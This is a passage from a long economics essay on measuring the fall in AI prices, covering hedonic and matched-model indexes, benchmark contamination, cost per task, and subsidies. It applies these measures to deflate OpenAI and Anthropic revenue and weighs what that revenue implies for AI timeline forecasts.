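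The same study shows that simpler indexes measure the fall in prices poorly. The average price that buyers paid per token fell only 17 percent a year, because many of them moved to better models instead of taking the whole saving. An unweighted matched-model index fell 14 percent a year. The token-weighted version rose about 11 percent, because two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had started at promotional prices that their developers later raised.

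Weighting by usage probably explains part of the difference between the two hedonic indexes. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by 1.94 log points a year without weights and 3.07 with them, or about 7-fold and 22-fold. Heavily used models seem to improve in value faster than the full range of models on sale, many of which have few customers. The sample covers one marketplace in one year, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

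Weighting by tokens is not ideal for deflating revenue either. If one model sells ten times as many tokens as another at a tenth of the price, both bring in the same revenue, but the first gets ten times the weight.

An earlier OECD price index fell by a total of about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025. Zhu calculates that this is an annual decline of 0.88 log points, or about 58 percent. The OECD index covers other kinds of AI besides text and code, and weights them by an assumed pattern of demand.

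Posted prices fall more slowly when they are not adjusted for quality. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorts models into three price bands and finds that prices halve every 1.1 years in the cheapest band and every 1.55 years in the middle one. In the top band, time explains only 3 percent of the variation in price. The bands distort these trends. The top band contains only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a successor priced at $4 counts as mid-priced and its lower price is left out of the top band's trend.

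### When models have seen the test

Any price index that relies on benchmarks is vulnerable to contamination, which happens when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions. The model then scores higher than its ability warrants, and the index counts the difference as better quality.

Zhu compared models from different years to look for signs that newer ones had trained on questions from the anchor benchmarks. One sign would be newer models doing better on a benchmark than their overall capability predicts. On six of the nine anchors that Zhu could test this way, the relationship between score and overall capability differed by year. This suggests that some models trained on the questions but doesn't prove it, because newer models also differ from older ones in other ways.

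Leaving out the six benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of models (the old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.998). But it makes the estimated price fall slower, by an amount that depends on how the index handles errors in measured capability.

| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten anchors (fall per year) | Without the six flagged anchors (fall per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's margin of error (main method) | 0.51 log points, 40 percent | 0.34 log points, 29 percent |
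| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average of models that entered in the same month | 0.75 log points, 53 percent | 0.35 log points, 30 percent |
| No correction | 0.89 log points, 59 percent | 0.38 log points, 32 percent |

The main method gives the slowest fall in prices because the random draws don't use prices, which weakens the measured link between price and capability. Removing the benchmarks has a large and clear effect with the other two methods, but with the main method the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

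Two capability scales can rank models in the same order and still give very different rates of price decline. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per million tokens and an expensive one costs $4, and a year later each is replaced at the same price by a model half a point more capable. If the scale puts the cheap and expensive models one point apart, buyers pay four times as much for a full point and twice as much for half a point, so the hedonic index falls by half. If another scale puts them two points apart and the new models are still half a point better, half a point multiplies the price by only 1.41, and the index falls 29 percent. Both scales rank the four models in the same order.

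The pattern was similar in Zhu's data. Without the flagged benchmarks, and with no correction for error, the measured improvement over time stayed at roughly 1.5 standard deviations, but the extra price associated with one standard deviation of capability fell by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48 log points.

Zhu does not know which version is right. The list of suspect benchmarks came from the same scores, so the slower rates cannot confirm contamination. A fall of 30 to 60 percent a year describes these results better than 40 percent alone, though that range leaves out sampling error.

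Contamination can affect the cost of reaching a fixed score even more directly. A small, cheap model that has trained on the test questions may pass a threshold it would otherwise miss, and one such model is enough to set a record-low price for that score.

### Longer reasoning and the cost of a task

A token is a poor unit for comparing models that think for different lengths of time. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. In log points,

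change in cost per task = change in price per token + change in tokens per task

Gundlach and colleagues give the example of tokens that become ten times cheaper, but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as much computation. The cost of the best available answer then rises tenfold.

In their data, the cost of running the highest-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Higher spending was also associated with about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond. Among models that offered the best score for their cost, scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 when the cost of running the test was held fixed.

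These rising costs are compatible with a five- to tenfold fall in the cost of a fixed score. Each year's best model is better than the last, so its cost is not the price of a constant product. A firm that always intends to buy the best model can use this cost to plan its budget. Using it as a deflator would be badly wrong, because that would mean counting better answers as inflation.

An ideal index would track the price of a completed task and adjust for capability. Zhu tried to build one by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks. One version of the index rises 0.31 log points a year, another rises 0.79, and the third falls 0.48. All three uncertainty intervals include zero, so we can't tell from these data whether the price is rising or falling.

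The main weakness is the token counts. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. Two thirds of the observations therefore combine an older price with a later token count. If a developer had shortened an existing model's answers in early 2026, the index would wrongly use the shorter length for 2025 as well.

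These results are not evidence against Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, because Zhu's prices per task cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data. With most of those models missing, Zhu's index cannot be used to measure how fast the lowest price of reaching a score fell.

Even a well-measured cost per question leaves out much of what businesses pay to get work done. A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary listed retries, software to check the output, and the person who signs off on it, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. For example, if a task needs $1 of AI and $9 of checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI lowers the total from $10 to $9.08, or 9 percent. Only the $1 matters for deflating an AI company's revenue, though, because the company does not receive the other $9.

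### Discounts and selling at a loss

Almost all these estimates use list prices. Large customers may pay less through negotiated contracts, and developers offer discounts for requests that can wait and for text that a model has already processed. Zhu found no public record of how these discounts have changed.

As with computers, a discount affects the measured rate only if it changes. Suppose customers paid list price in January 2025 and 30 percent less by July 2026. That would add 0.24 log points a year to the fall. Zhu's estimate would rise from 0.51 to 0.75 log points, or from a 40 percent annual fall to a 53 percent one. The same discount would matter much less to Epoch AI's estimate, which would rise from 13-fold to between 16- and 17-fold.

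AI companies may also be selling below cost. Nils Lehr, another commenter on Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested adding the companies' losses to their prices and expected the decline to look much flatter. The effect depends on how much the subsidy has grown. If prices fell 13-fold a year for two years while the share of costs they covered halved, costs still fell about 9-fold a year. If prices fell 40 percent a year instead, the same change in subsidy would mean that costs fell only 15 percent a year. A growing subsidy could therefore explain most of a slow price decline but not most of a very fast one.

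Models with openly available weights offer a partial check on how much of the fall in prices reflects lower running costs. Any company with suitable hardware can run such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year among these models and 5.3-fold among all models. On the mathematics test the figures were 4.7 and 11.7. Shrinking profit margins or growing subsidies may account for a good part of the fall in cost on the mathematics test, although the intervals around the estimates are wide and companies that host open models can lose money too. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

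We don't need to correct for the subsidy when converting revenue into volume. Revenue is what customers paid, so the right deflator is the price they paid, even if it did not cover the seller's costs. The subsidy matters for forecasts, because prices may rise when investors stop holding them down.

### How official statistics price AI

According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software for its consumer price index using a matched-model method without hedonic adjustment. Applied to AI, that method would miss nearly all the improvement from new models. Brookings notes that for AI systems firms build for their own use, statistical agencies often add up production costs and apply a general software deflator. As with older software, such an index can hardly show a fall in cost.

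The official software index has recently been rising steeply. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, report that this category made an unprecedented contribution to US core inflation between November 2025 and March 2026. According to the Richmond Fed, the category's prices were 14.5 percent higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, the largest increase since the series began in 1977.

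That increase does not show that AI became more expensive, because the category also includes products such as video games and portable memory devices. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) reports that the way statisticians count these products contributed to the increase. Using a general software index for AI can therefore be misleading. If an AI company's revenue doubled in a year, deflating it with a 14.5 percent price rise would give volume growth of 75 percent. With the 71 percent price fall that Zhang and colleagues estimate, volume would be nearly seven times the previous year's.

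Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, economists who study new technology, have proposed experimental price indexes that would use benchmark scores to adjust software prices for quality. Zhu describes a similar approach in a 2023 study by two authors at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who estimated hedonic models for cloud computing, partly with the providers' own performance benchmarks, to explore what the bureau might adopt later.

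Zhu's results suggest that such an index for AI is feasible, but that the agency would have to publish its methodological choices along with the number. Removing six benchmarks can cut the measured price decline from 59 to 32 percent a year, and a user who saw only one of those figures couldn't tell how much it depended on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu also recommends measuring tokens per task every month, because nobody can later reconstruct the cost of a task without that data.

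### Which rate to use

The 71 percent fall is the best starting point among these estimates for deflating revenue from API sales, because it covers many models and gives more weight to those that people use. Zhu's unweighted 40 percent is a reasonable low estimate. Neither index covers consumer subscriptions, whose quality-adjusted prices may have fallen at a different rate.

The cost of reaching a fixed score helps estimate when a task that today's best models can barely do will be cheap enough for wide use. Deflating a whole company's revenue by a 13-fold fall in that cost would overstate volume if most customers keep buying newer models at similar prices. The average price per token is the right deflator only for counting tokens.

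| Estimate | What it holds constant | Period | Weights | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Benchmark score, cost per question | 2023–26 | None, cheapest model | 13-fold (92 percent) |
| Epoch AI (Cottier and colleagues) | Benchmark score, price per token | November 2021 to February 2025 | None, cheapest model | 9- to 900-fold (89 to 99.9 percent) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cost of running the test | April 2024 to November 2025 | None, best models for their cost | 5- to 10-fold (80 to 90 percent) |
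| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Capability, speed and other features, price per token | February 2024 to October 2026 | Tokens sold | 71 percent |
| OECD | Model characteristics | March 2023 to January 2025 | Assumed demand | About 58 percent |
| Zhu, hedonic | Capability, price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | None | 40 percent (29 to 59 in other versions) |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price | Nothing, price paid per token | February 2024 to October 2026 | Tokens sold | 17 percent |
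| Zhu, matched-model | The model itself, price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | None | 7 percent |
| Zhu, completed task | Capability, cost per task | Up to 16 months to July 2026 | None | Not established |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best model | Nothing, cost of running the top scorer | April 2024 to November 2025 | None | Rise of 3- to 18-fold |

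## Turning AI revenue into the volume of AI delivered

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to You and Bye. That is 4.6 times as much. The growth in volume is 4.6 multiplied by the factor by which the price of AI fell over the year. Published estimates of the fall in price give very different results for volume growth.

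| Price measure | Times cheaper per year | Growth in volume in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index (Zhu) | 1.07 | × 4.9 |
| Hedonic index, unweighted (Zhu) | 1.7 | × 7.8 |
| Hedonic index, weighted by tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.4 | × 16 |
| Fixed-score cost (Roodman) | 13 | × 60 |

The highest volume estimate is twelve times the lowest, entirely because they use different deflators. Disagreements about revenue have a much smaller effect. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $105 billion in August 2026, while Axios (2026), using data from the research platform Funda, puts it at about $120 billion in late July. Using the higher figure would raise the estimated volume by 14 percent.

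An average yearly rate can also be wrong for a particular year. Zhu's 1.7-fold rate is an average over the 18 months to July 2026, but the index fell only in 2025, when AI became about 2.3 times cheaper. Using the 2025 index raises that year's volume growth from 7.8-fold to about 10-fold. For 2026, the average rate would overstate volume growth. Revenue grew 3.5-fold between January and August while the index stayed roughly flat, so by this measure nearly all the revenue growth was growth in volume.

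### Matching the deflator to the purchases

A deflator has to follow the prices of what customers buy, and most of their spending does not go to the cheapest model that matches an old score. On OpenRouter, the marketplace behind the 3.4-fold estimate, Zhang and colleagues found that ten model versions account for 88 percent of paid revenue in the median week, though which ten changes often. A typical frontier version (one in the top tenth for capability when it appears) loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and keeps about 4 percent of that share after a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of paid revenue in early 2025, but lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor.

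Customers who switch like this often pay about the same price for a better model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price per token on OpenRouter was roughly constant during 2025, while the score of the model behind the median token rose steadily from 0.30 to 0.44 on a composite index of benchmarks. A good deflator should count that improvement as extra volume, valued at what it is worth to buyers. Using fixed-score cost as the deflator instead means assuming that every buyer could have stayed at the old level and taken the largest available saving.

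Many customers don't take that saving. Demirer and colleagues found that models with openly available weights cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Yet in Nagle and Yue's (2025) data, closed models received an average of 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Buyers may value reliability or privacy, which the benchmarks don't measure, or they may not shop around. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 36 percent of applications on OpenRouter used more than one model in the latest month of its data.

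Deflating revenue by fixed-score cost can then greatly overstate growth in volume. Suppose customers buy 10 million tokens from a closed model at $10 per million, for $100. An open model with the same score appears at $1 per million, and customers move a fifth of their use to it. They now pay $80 for 8 million tokens and $2 for the other 2 million. If the score captures everything they care about, volume has not changed. But fixed-score cost has fallen tenfold, so deflating by it gives $82 ÷ 0.1 = $820, an apparent eightfold rise. The average price paid fell only from $10 to $8.20 per million, and deflating by that gives $82 ÷ 0.82 = $100, which correctly shows no change in volume.

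The average price works here only because quality stayed the same. In practice quality changes, so the token-weighted hedonic index is the best of the four for total revenue. But it comes from a marketplace that Nagle and Yue estimate handles just under 1 percent of the market, and it leaves out subscriptions and large negotiated contracts. The 16-fold result is therefore more reliable for sales to developers than for everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell. If prices fell more slowly for other customers, a reasonable estimate for 2025 is between 8- and 16-fold.

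Fixed-score cost is the right deflator for a customer whose job never gets harder. For a shop that uses AI to translate product descriptions, the models of 2024 may have been good enough. If it keeps switching to the cheapest model that is good enough, its budget buys many times more translation each year. Usage on OpenRouter is consistent with this. A frontier version's share of programming tokens halves in nine weeks, but its share of translation tokens showed no decline over the first year. Total revenue comes from both kinds of customer, and programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies.

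A matched-model index suits customers who never change models, but OpenRouter seems to have few of them, because revenue moves quickly to new versions. If the aim were only to count tokens, dividing revenue by the average price paid would imply growth of about 5.6-fold in 2025.

A single deflator could soon fit even less well, because prices may rise for some customers and fall for others. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing capacity to raise the price of the most capable models, especially for long agent tasks, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones.

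### Comparing volume with token counts

Token counts need no price index, but their growth rate varies widely by source. OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold, or about 36-fold a year. That is more than double the growth in the two companies' volume in 2025, even when their volume is calculated with the 3.4-fold deflator.

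Much of the difference arises because the marketplace was gaining customers faster than the industry as a whole. Zhang and colleagues calculate that OpenRouter's paid revenue grew 10- to 30-fold a year (2.3 to 3.4 log points), much faster than the largest developers grew. Its token growth has also slowed. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) reports that tokens rose 11-fold in the year to April 2026 among the vendors it tracks.

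Other companies publish occasional totals. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that Google's models were processing about 980 trillion tokens a month by mid-2025. The investment firm a16z puts OpenAI's API at 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. Demirer and colleagues cite a figure of 100 trillion tokens for Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry in the second quarter of 2025.

| Service | Date | Tokens per day |
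|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | Second quarter of 2025 | 1.1 trillion |
| Google's models | Mid-2025 | 33 trillion |
| OpenAI's API | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion |
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | Over 1 trillion |
| OpenRouter | October 2026 | 23 trillion |

These totals are too patchy to add up. Some companies count every token a model processes, while others count only the tokens it writes, and a request that passes through OpenRouter to OpenAI appears in both companies' counts. *Photons = Tokens* gives a range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day worldwide, which is too wide to say much about one year's growth. But Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's token volume grew no faster than the volume Google reports, which suggests that very fast token growth was not confined to one marketplace.

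Even a perfect count of tokens would not measure the volume of AI delivered, because the amount of work a token represents varies. By Codesota's tally, the most expensive vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much per token as others, so two companies with equal token counts may be delivering very different amounts of work.

The same job can also take more or fewer tokens. If a programmer gives an AI model 50,000 tokens of code and asks one question about it, the count is a little over 50,000. If an agent works on the same code in 20 steps and sends all of it each time, the count exceeds a million. Discounts for repeated text keep the bill from rising nearly as much, and the result may be hardly any more useful. Average prices built from OpenRouter's public pages don't include those discounts. They are averages of list prices, as *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* points out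 about the series of Demirer and colleagues.

A move to cheap models also raises the token count much faster than spending. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026) estimates that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to over half by July. Token volume nearly tripled, and OpenRouter's revenue per token fell about 60 percent. Multiplying those two changes gives only a 1.2-fold rise in revenue, but growth of 29 percent a month, the figure in the title, would give a 2.8-fold rise in four months. At least one of the estimates must be wrong or refer to a different period.

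### Comparing volume with chip capacity

Computing capacity sets a looser limit on how much AI companies can deliver. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI computing capacity, measured in calculations per second, grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold. The second figure uses an index that also accounts for memory and for communication between chips, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* explains. Agents work with long texts, and memory can limit how many of them a chip serves at once, so newer chips increased capacity for running agents by more than they increased calculating speed.

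Most of the world's AI chips do not serve OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies' computing power grew around fourfold a year. Comparing that growth with the growth in their deflated revenue shows how much more paid, quality-adjusted AI each unit of computing power would have had to deliver.

| Estimated growth in volume in 2025 | Growth in computing power | Required growth in volume per unit of computing power |
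|---|---|---|
| × 7.8 | × 4 | × 2 |
| × 16 | × 4 | × 4 |
| × 60 | × 4 | × 15 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold each year. With four times the computing power, volume would then grow 12-fold, which is between the results from the two hedonic indexes. Some of this agreement could be luck, because AI companies also use their chips to train new models and to serve people who don't pay. If the share of computing power that served paying customers rose from 20 to 40 percent, volume could double with no improvement in efficiency. Still, 60-fold growth would require a 15-fold gain in volume per unit of computing power in a single year. That would take a large shift of this kind on top of unusually fast progress in algorithms, which is another reason to doubt the 60-fold figure.

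Chip capacity cannot replace deflated revenue as a measure of the volume of AI delivered, because it includes idle chips and, like the counts of older computers, leaves out gains from better software.

### Free use, subscriptions and accounting

Deflated revenue covers only the AI that customers pay for, so it leaves out people who use a free chatbot. If 10 million of them began paying $20 a month, annual revenue would rise by $2.4 billion even if they used the chatbot only as much as before.

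Free and paying users can also benefit from better models without any change in revenue. Caoui (2025) studied people's choices between chatbot answers in randomised comparisons. He estimates that consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, rose by 38 to 54 percent per user between 2024 and 2025, or $37 to $53 a month. This measures benefit, so it cannot simply be added to volume, but it gives some idea of how much revenue leaves out.

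Flat subscriptions hide growth in use in a different way. Suppose a subscriber who pays $200 a month goes from asking occasional questions to running agents all day, using 20 times as many tokens. Revenue stays the same, but the price per token falls 95 percent. An index of API list prices would not include that fall, so deflating subscription revenue with that index would miss the extra use. The gap could be large. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each per month at OpenAI's usage-based prices. Cheaper settings would have reduced that to about $3,000 each, still far more than any subscription. Few subscribers use anything like that much, and companies can limit those who try.

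The revenue figures are extrapolations from short periods. Epoch AI compiles them from company disclosures and press reports, which may define annualised revenue differently. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, by Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo, gives the usual definition, the previous month's revenue multiplied by 12. gmt8press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) reports that OpenAI multiplies the past four weeks' revenue by 12. That covers only 48 weeks, so at a steady pace it understates a full year's sales by about 8 percent. The choice of weeks matters more, since extrapolating from OpenAI's best recent week would have given about $30 billion instead of $25 billion.

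When revenue is growing fast, the run rate is much higher than the revenue a company collected over the previous twelve months. At the pace of early 2026, which You and Bye put at 7.5-fold a year, revenue rises about 18 percent a month, and the previous twelve months' revenue is less than half the run rate. This gap does not distort growth if the company uses the same definition at both dates. But an analyst who deflates a run rate needs the price in the month it is based on, because the year's average price would be higher and understate volume.

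Adding up the revenue of different companies can count the same money twice. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports nearly $80 billion in revenue for 34 AI start-ups, some of which sell models while others sell applications that run on models. If a customer pays $100 for a coding application and its maker pays $60 of that to Anthropic, the two companies together report $160 of revenue. An estimate by the newsletter Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, removes such duplicates and puts the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

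Sales through cloud platforms raise a similar problem. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only the part it receives. Anthropic's revenue grew faster in 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion, so its method slightly inflates the growth of the combined total. Even if all of Anthropic's sales had gone through clouds that kept 30 percent, counting only Anthropic's share would reduce the growth in combined revenue from 4.6-fold to 4.4-fold. The difference in accounting matters much more for comparing the two companies than for deflating their combined revenue.

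AI companies' own use does not appear as revenue either, and it has been growing very quickly. OpenAI (2026) reports that the median user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, or growth of almost 80 percent a month. Epoch AI later found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Such use could speed up the development of better models, but customers will see the effects only later. Internal use also takes up chips, so its rapid growth would make computing capacity rise faster than the volume sold.

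### How demand responds to lower prices

Most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI are near or below 1, which would mean that lower prices alone leave revenue flat or reduce it. The published estimates measure several different responses.

Demirer and colleagues compare companies that host the same open model at different prices. When a host charges 1 percent less than usual, it sells about 1.1 percent more tokens. Much of that increase probably comes from customers switching from rival hosts, since the model is identical. OpenRouter also automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts, which accounts for part of the increase. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect demand across the whole market to respond much less to price, at least in the short run.

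Comparisons between models give even lower figures. *State of AI* (2026) finds that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, but expensive models also tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price. Anthropic had a similar problem when it compared tasks in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Customers used AI more often for kinds of work that cost more per task, presumably because that work was worth more to them. Once Anthropic held other characteristics of the tasks constant, a 1 percent higher cost was associated with 0.29 percent less use.

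Zhang and colleagues estimate how sensitive a model version's share of tokens is to its price. They find an elasticity of 0.69 when comparing different versions and 0.87 when following versions whose developers changed the price. They also infer the elasticity from developers' profit margins, because a company that sets prices to maximise profit can charge a high margin only if customers are not very sensitive to price. This method gives an elasticity of up to about 2, but companies may not be maximising profit while they are using investors' money to compete for customers, so the assumption behind it is doubtful.

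The table applies each estimate to the whole market to show how a 71 percent fall in price would affect revenue if nothing else changed.

| Source | Response measured | Elasticity | Revenue after a 71 percent price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Use of cheaper and dearer models | 0.05 to 0.07 | × 0.3 |
| *Anthropic Economic Index report* | Use of AI for costlier tasks | 0.29 | × 0.4 |
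| Zhang and colleagues | Shares of different model versions | 0.69 | × 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Share after a version's own price change | 0.87 | × 0.85 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sales of one model by different hosts | 1.11 | × 1.15 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Implied by profit margins | About 2 | × 3.4 |

Actual revenue rose 4.6-fold in 2025. For the price fall alone to explain that, the elasticity would have to be about 2.2, above every estimate in the table. With Zhu's slower price decline, it would have to be 4. So other causes, such as new customers and jobs that earlier models could not do, must have contributed a good deal. You and Bye suggest, for example, that coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to cause a jump in demand.

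Use of a new model can also grow because it replaces an older model or because it adds to total use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Demirer and colleagues saw it replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost token for token. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seemed to add to total use without taking much from its rivals. Because its tokens cost little, that increase may have added very little to revenue.

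All these estimates mostly capture quick reactions to prices. A company may need a year to redesign its customer service around cheap AI, and that response would not show up in data on daily price differences between hosts. The long-run elasticity could well be above 1 even if the short-run elasticity is below 1. Nobody has yet measured the long-run elasticity, because the market is only a few years old and prices, capabilities and the number of customers have all changed together.

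## Using AI revenue as evidence about timelines

By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $105 billion a year. If that revenue tripled every year, You and Bye calculate, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years. They call the extrapolation very naive and do not offer it as a forecast. But either growth will slow sharply within those six years, or AI will have reshaped the economy by then.

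Forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones both use AI revenue as evidence. They disagree mostly about how soon revenue growth will slow and how much revenue would show that transformative AI has arrived.

### Revenue as evidence for short timelines

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* argues that plausible extrapolations of what people pay for AI are "arguably the most direct empirical case" that it will become a large share of the economy within a decade. It also argues that hype may explain high company valuations but does not explain well what people spend on a tool they use every day. On this view, anyone with very long timelines must expect revenue growth to slow dramatically, and should say why.

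A reader of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* commented that the growth in AI revenue also fits an investment bubble, or useful narrow AI that won't soon lead to general AI. The bubble explanation has become less convincing as revenue has grown, although some of the customers are start-ups spending investors' money. The narrow-AI explanation is harder to dismiss, because good coding and office tools could earn hundreds of billions of dollars without transforming the economy.

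You and Bye think the answer depends partly on whether revenue grows because models improve or because more people adopt existing models. Adoption slows after a few years, but if each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption, growth can continue as long as the models improve. They expect that if benchmark scores keep rising and combined revenue passes $300 billion in the next year, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops. A trillion dollars is only about 1 percent of the world economy.

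The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue in a three-step method for forecasting when AI will automate programming. The milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

1. Relate the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points.
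2. Project the index forward. It was rising 15 points a year, which would imply tenfold revenue growth, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold.
3. Guess how much the company would be earning when it reaches the milestone, and read off the date.

The guess in the third step matters less than one might expect. The table starts from the $65 billion a year in revenue that Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July 2026 and uses two invented thresholds.

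| Revenue growth per year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 2-fold | 3.9 | 7.3 |

If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the predicted date by only 15 months, compared with more than three years if revenue grows twofold a year. The method therefore works best if growth stays very fast, and whether it will is disputed.

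In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave revenue less weight than their estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, because they had a clearer idea of the speed-up that would correspond to an Automated Coder. Forecasts based on revenue, programmer speed-up and the length of tasks that AI can complete all gave similar dates. This agreement is encouraging, but the forecasts are not independent, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and say they may have leaned towards their existing views. Their overall median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

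Three months later the group shortened its timelines sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied above all on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. None of the forecasting methods it lists uses revenue. Giving priority to the METR estimate seems right, because even a rough direct measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research is better evidence about the next two years than sales are.

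### Revenue as evidence for long timelines

The most developed case for long timelines also starts from revenue. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argues that revenue is probably the most reliable trend to extrapolate, because nobody knows what benchmark score would correspond to automating all remote work. Extrapolating other economic trends can give absurd answers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu mention that extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has already automated would give a timeline of centuries, which they reject.

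Erdil bases his endpoint on the wages paid for jobs that people can do from home. Labour receives about 60 percent of US output, and these jobs account for 46 percent of US wages, so their wages total $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so a simple estimate for the world is $30 trillion. He lowers that to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

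If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. Erdil doubts the rate will hold. Internet companies' revenue roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but 25 years later it is still below $10 trillion. He therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. His median estimate is that remote work will be fully automated in about 20 years, and he gives a 30 percent chance that it happens within ten.

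The assumption about slowing matters far more than the starting point. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $105 billion in August 2026, and that revenue would have to double 7.6 times to reach $20 trillion. The latest doubling time that You and Bye report is roughly four months.

| How growth changes | Time to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| No slowdown, four months for every doubling | 2.5 years |
| Growth rate falls 30 percent with each doubling | 11 years |
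| Linear growth, $105 billion more every four months | 63 years |

The revenue data up to August 2026 don't rule out any of these rows. You and Bye see a hint of slowing within 2026, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. But they warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take literally.

The latest news fits a slowdown better, at least for OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that the company's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Competition may be part of the cause, and it moves revenue between companies without changing the total. Anthropic has won many business customers, although OpenAI said its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.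 The industry's combined revenue is therefore a better guide for forecasters than any one company's.

Erdil also pointed out that revenue had grown only as fast as the supply of chips. In early 2025 the industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, or its equivalent. That figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT launched, although the models had improved enormously. During 2025, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic still grew only slightly faster than their computing power, 4.6-fold compared with about fourfold. That probably changed in 2026. Even if their computing power kept growing at the 2025 pace, their revenue per unit of computing power rose by roughly half between January and August.

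### How revenue forecasts have fared

Most published forecasts of AI revenue have been too low, including those of people who expected fast progress.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* scenario, largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters for OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
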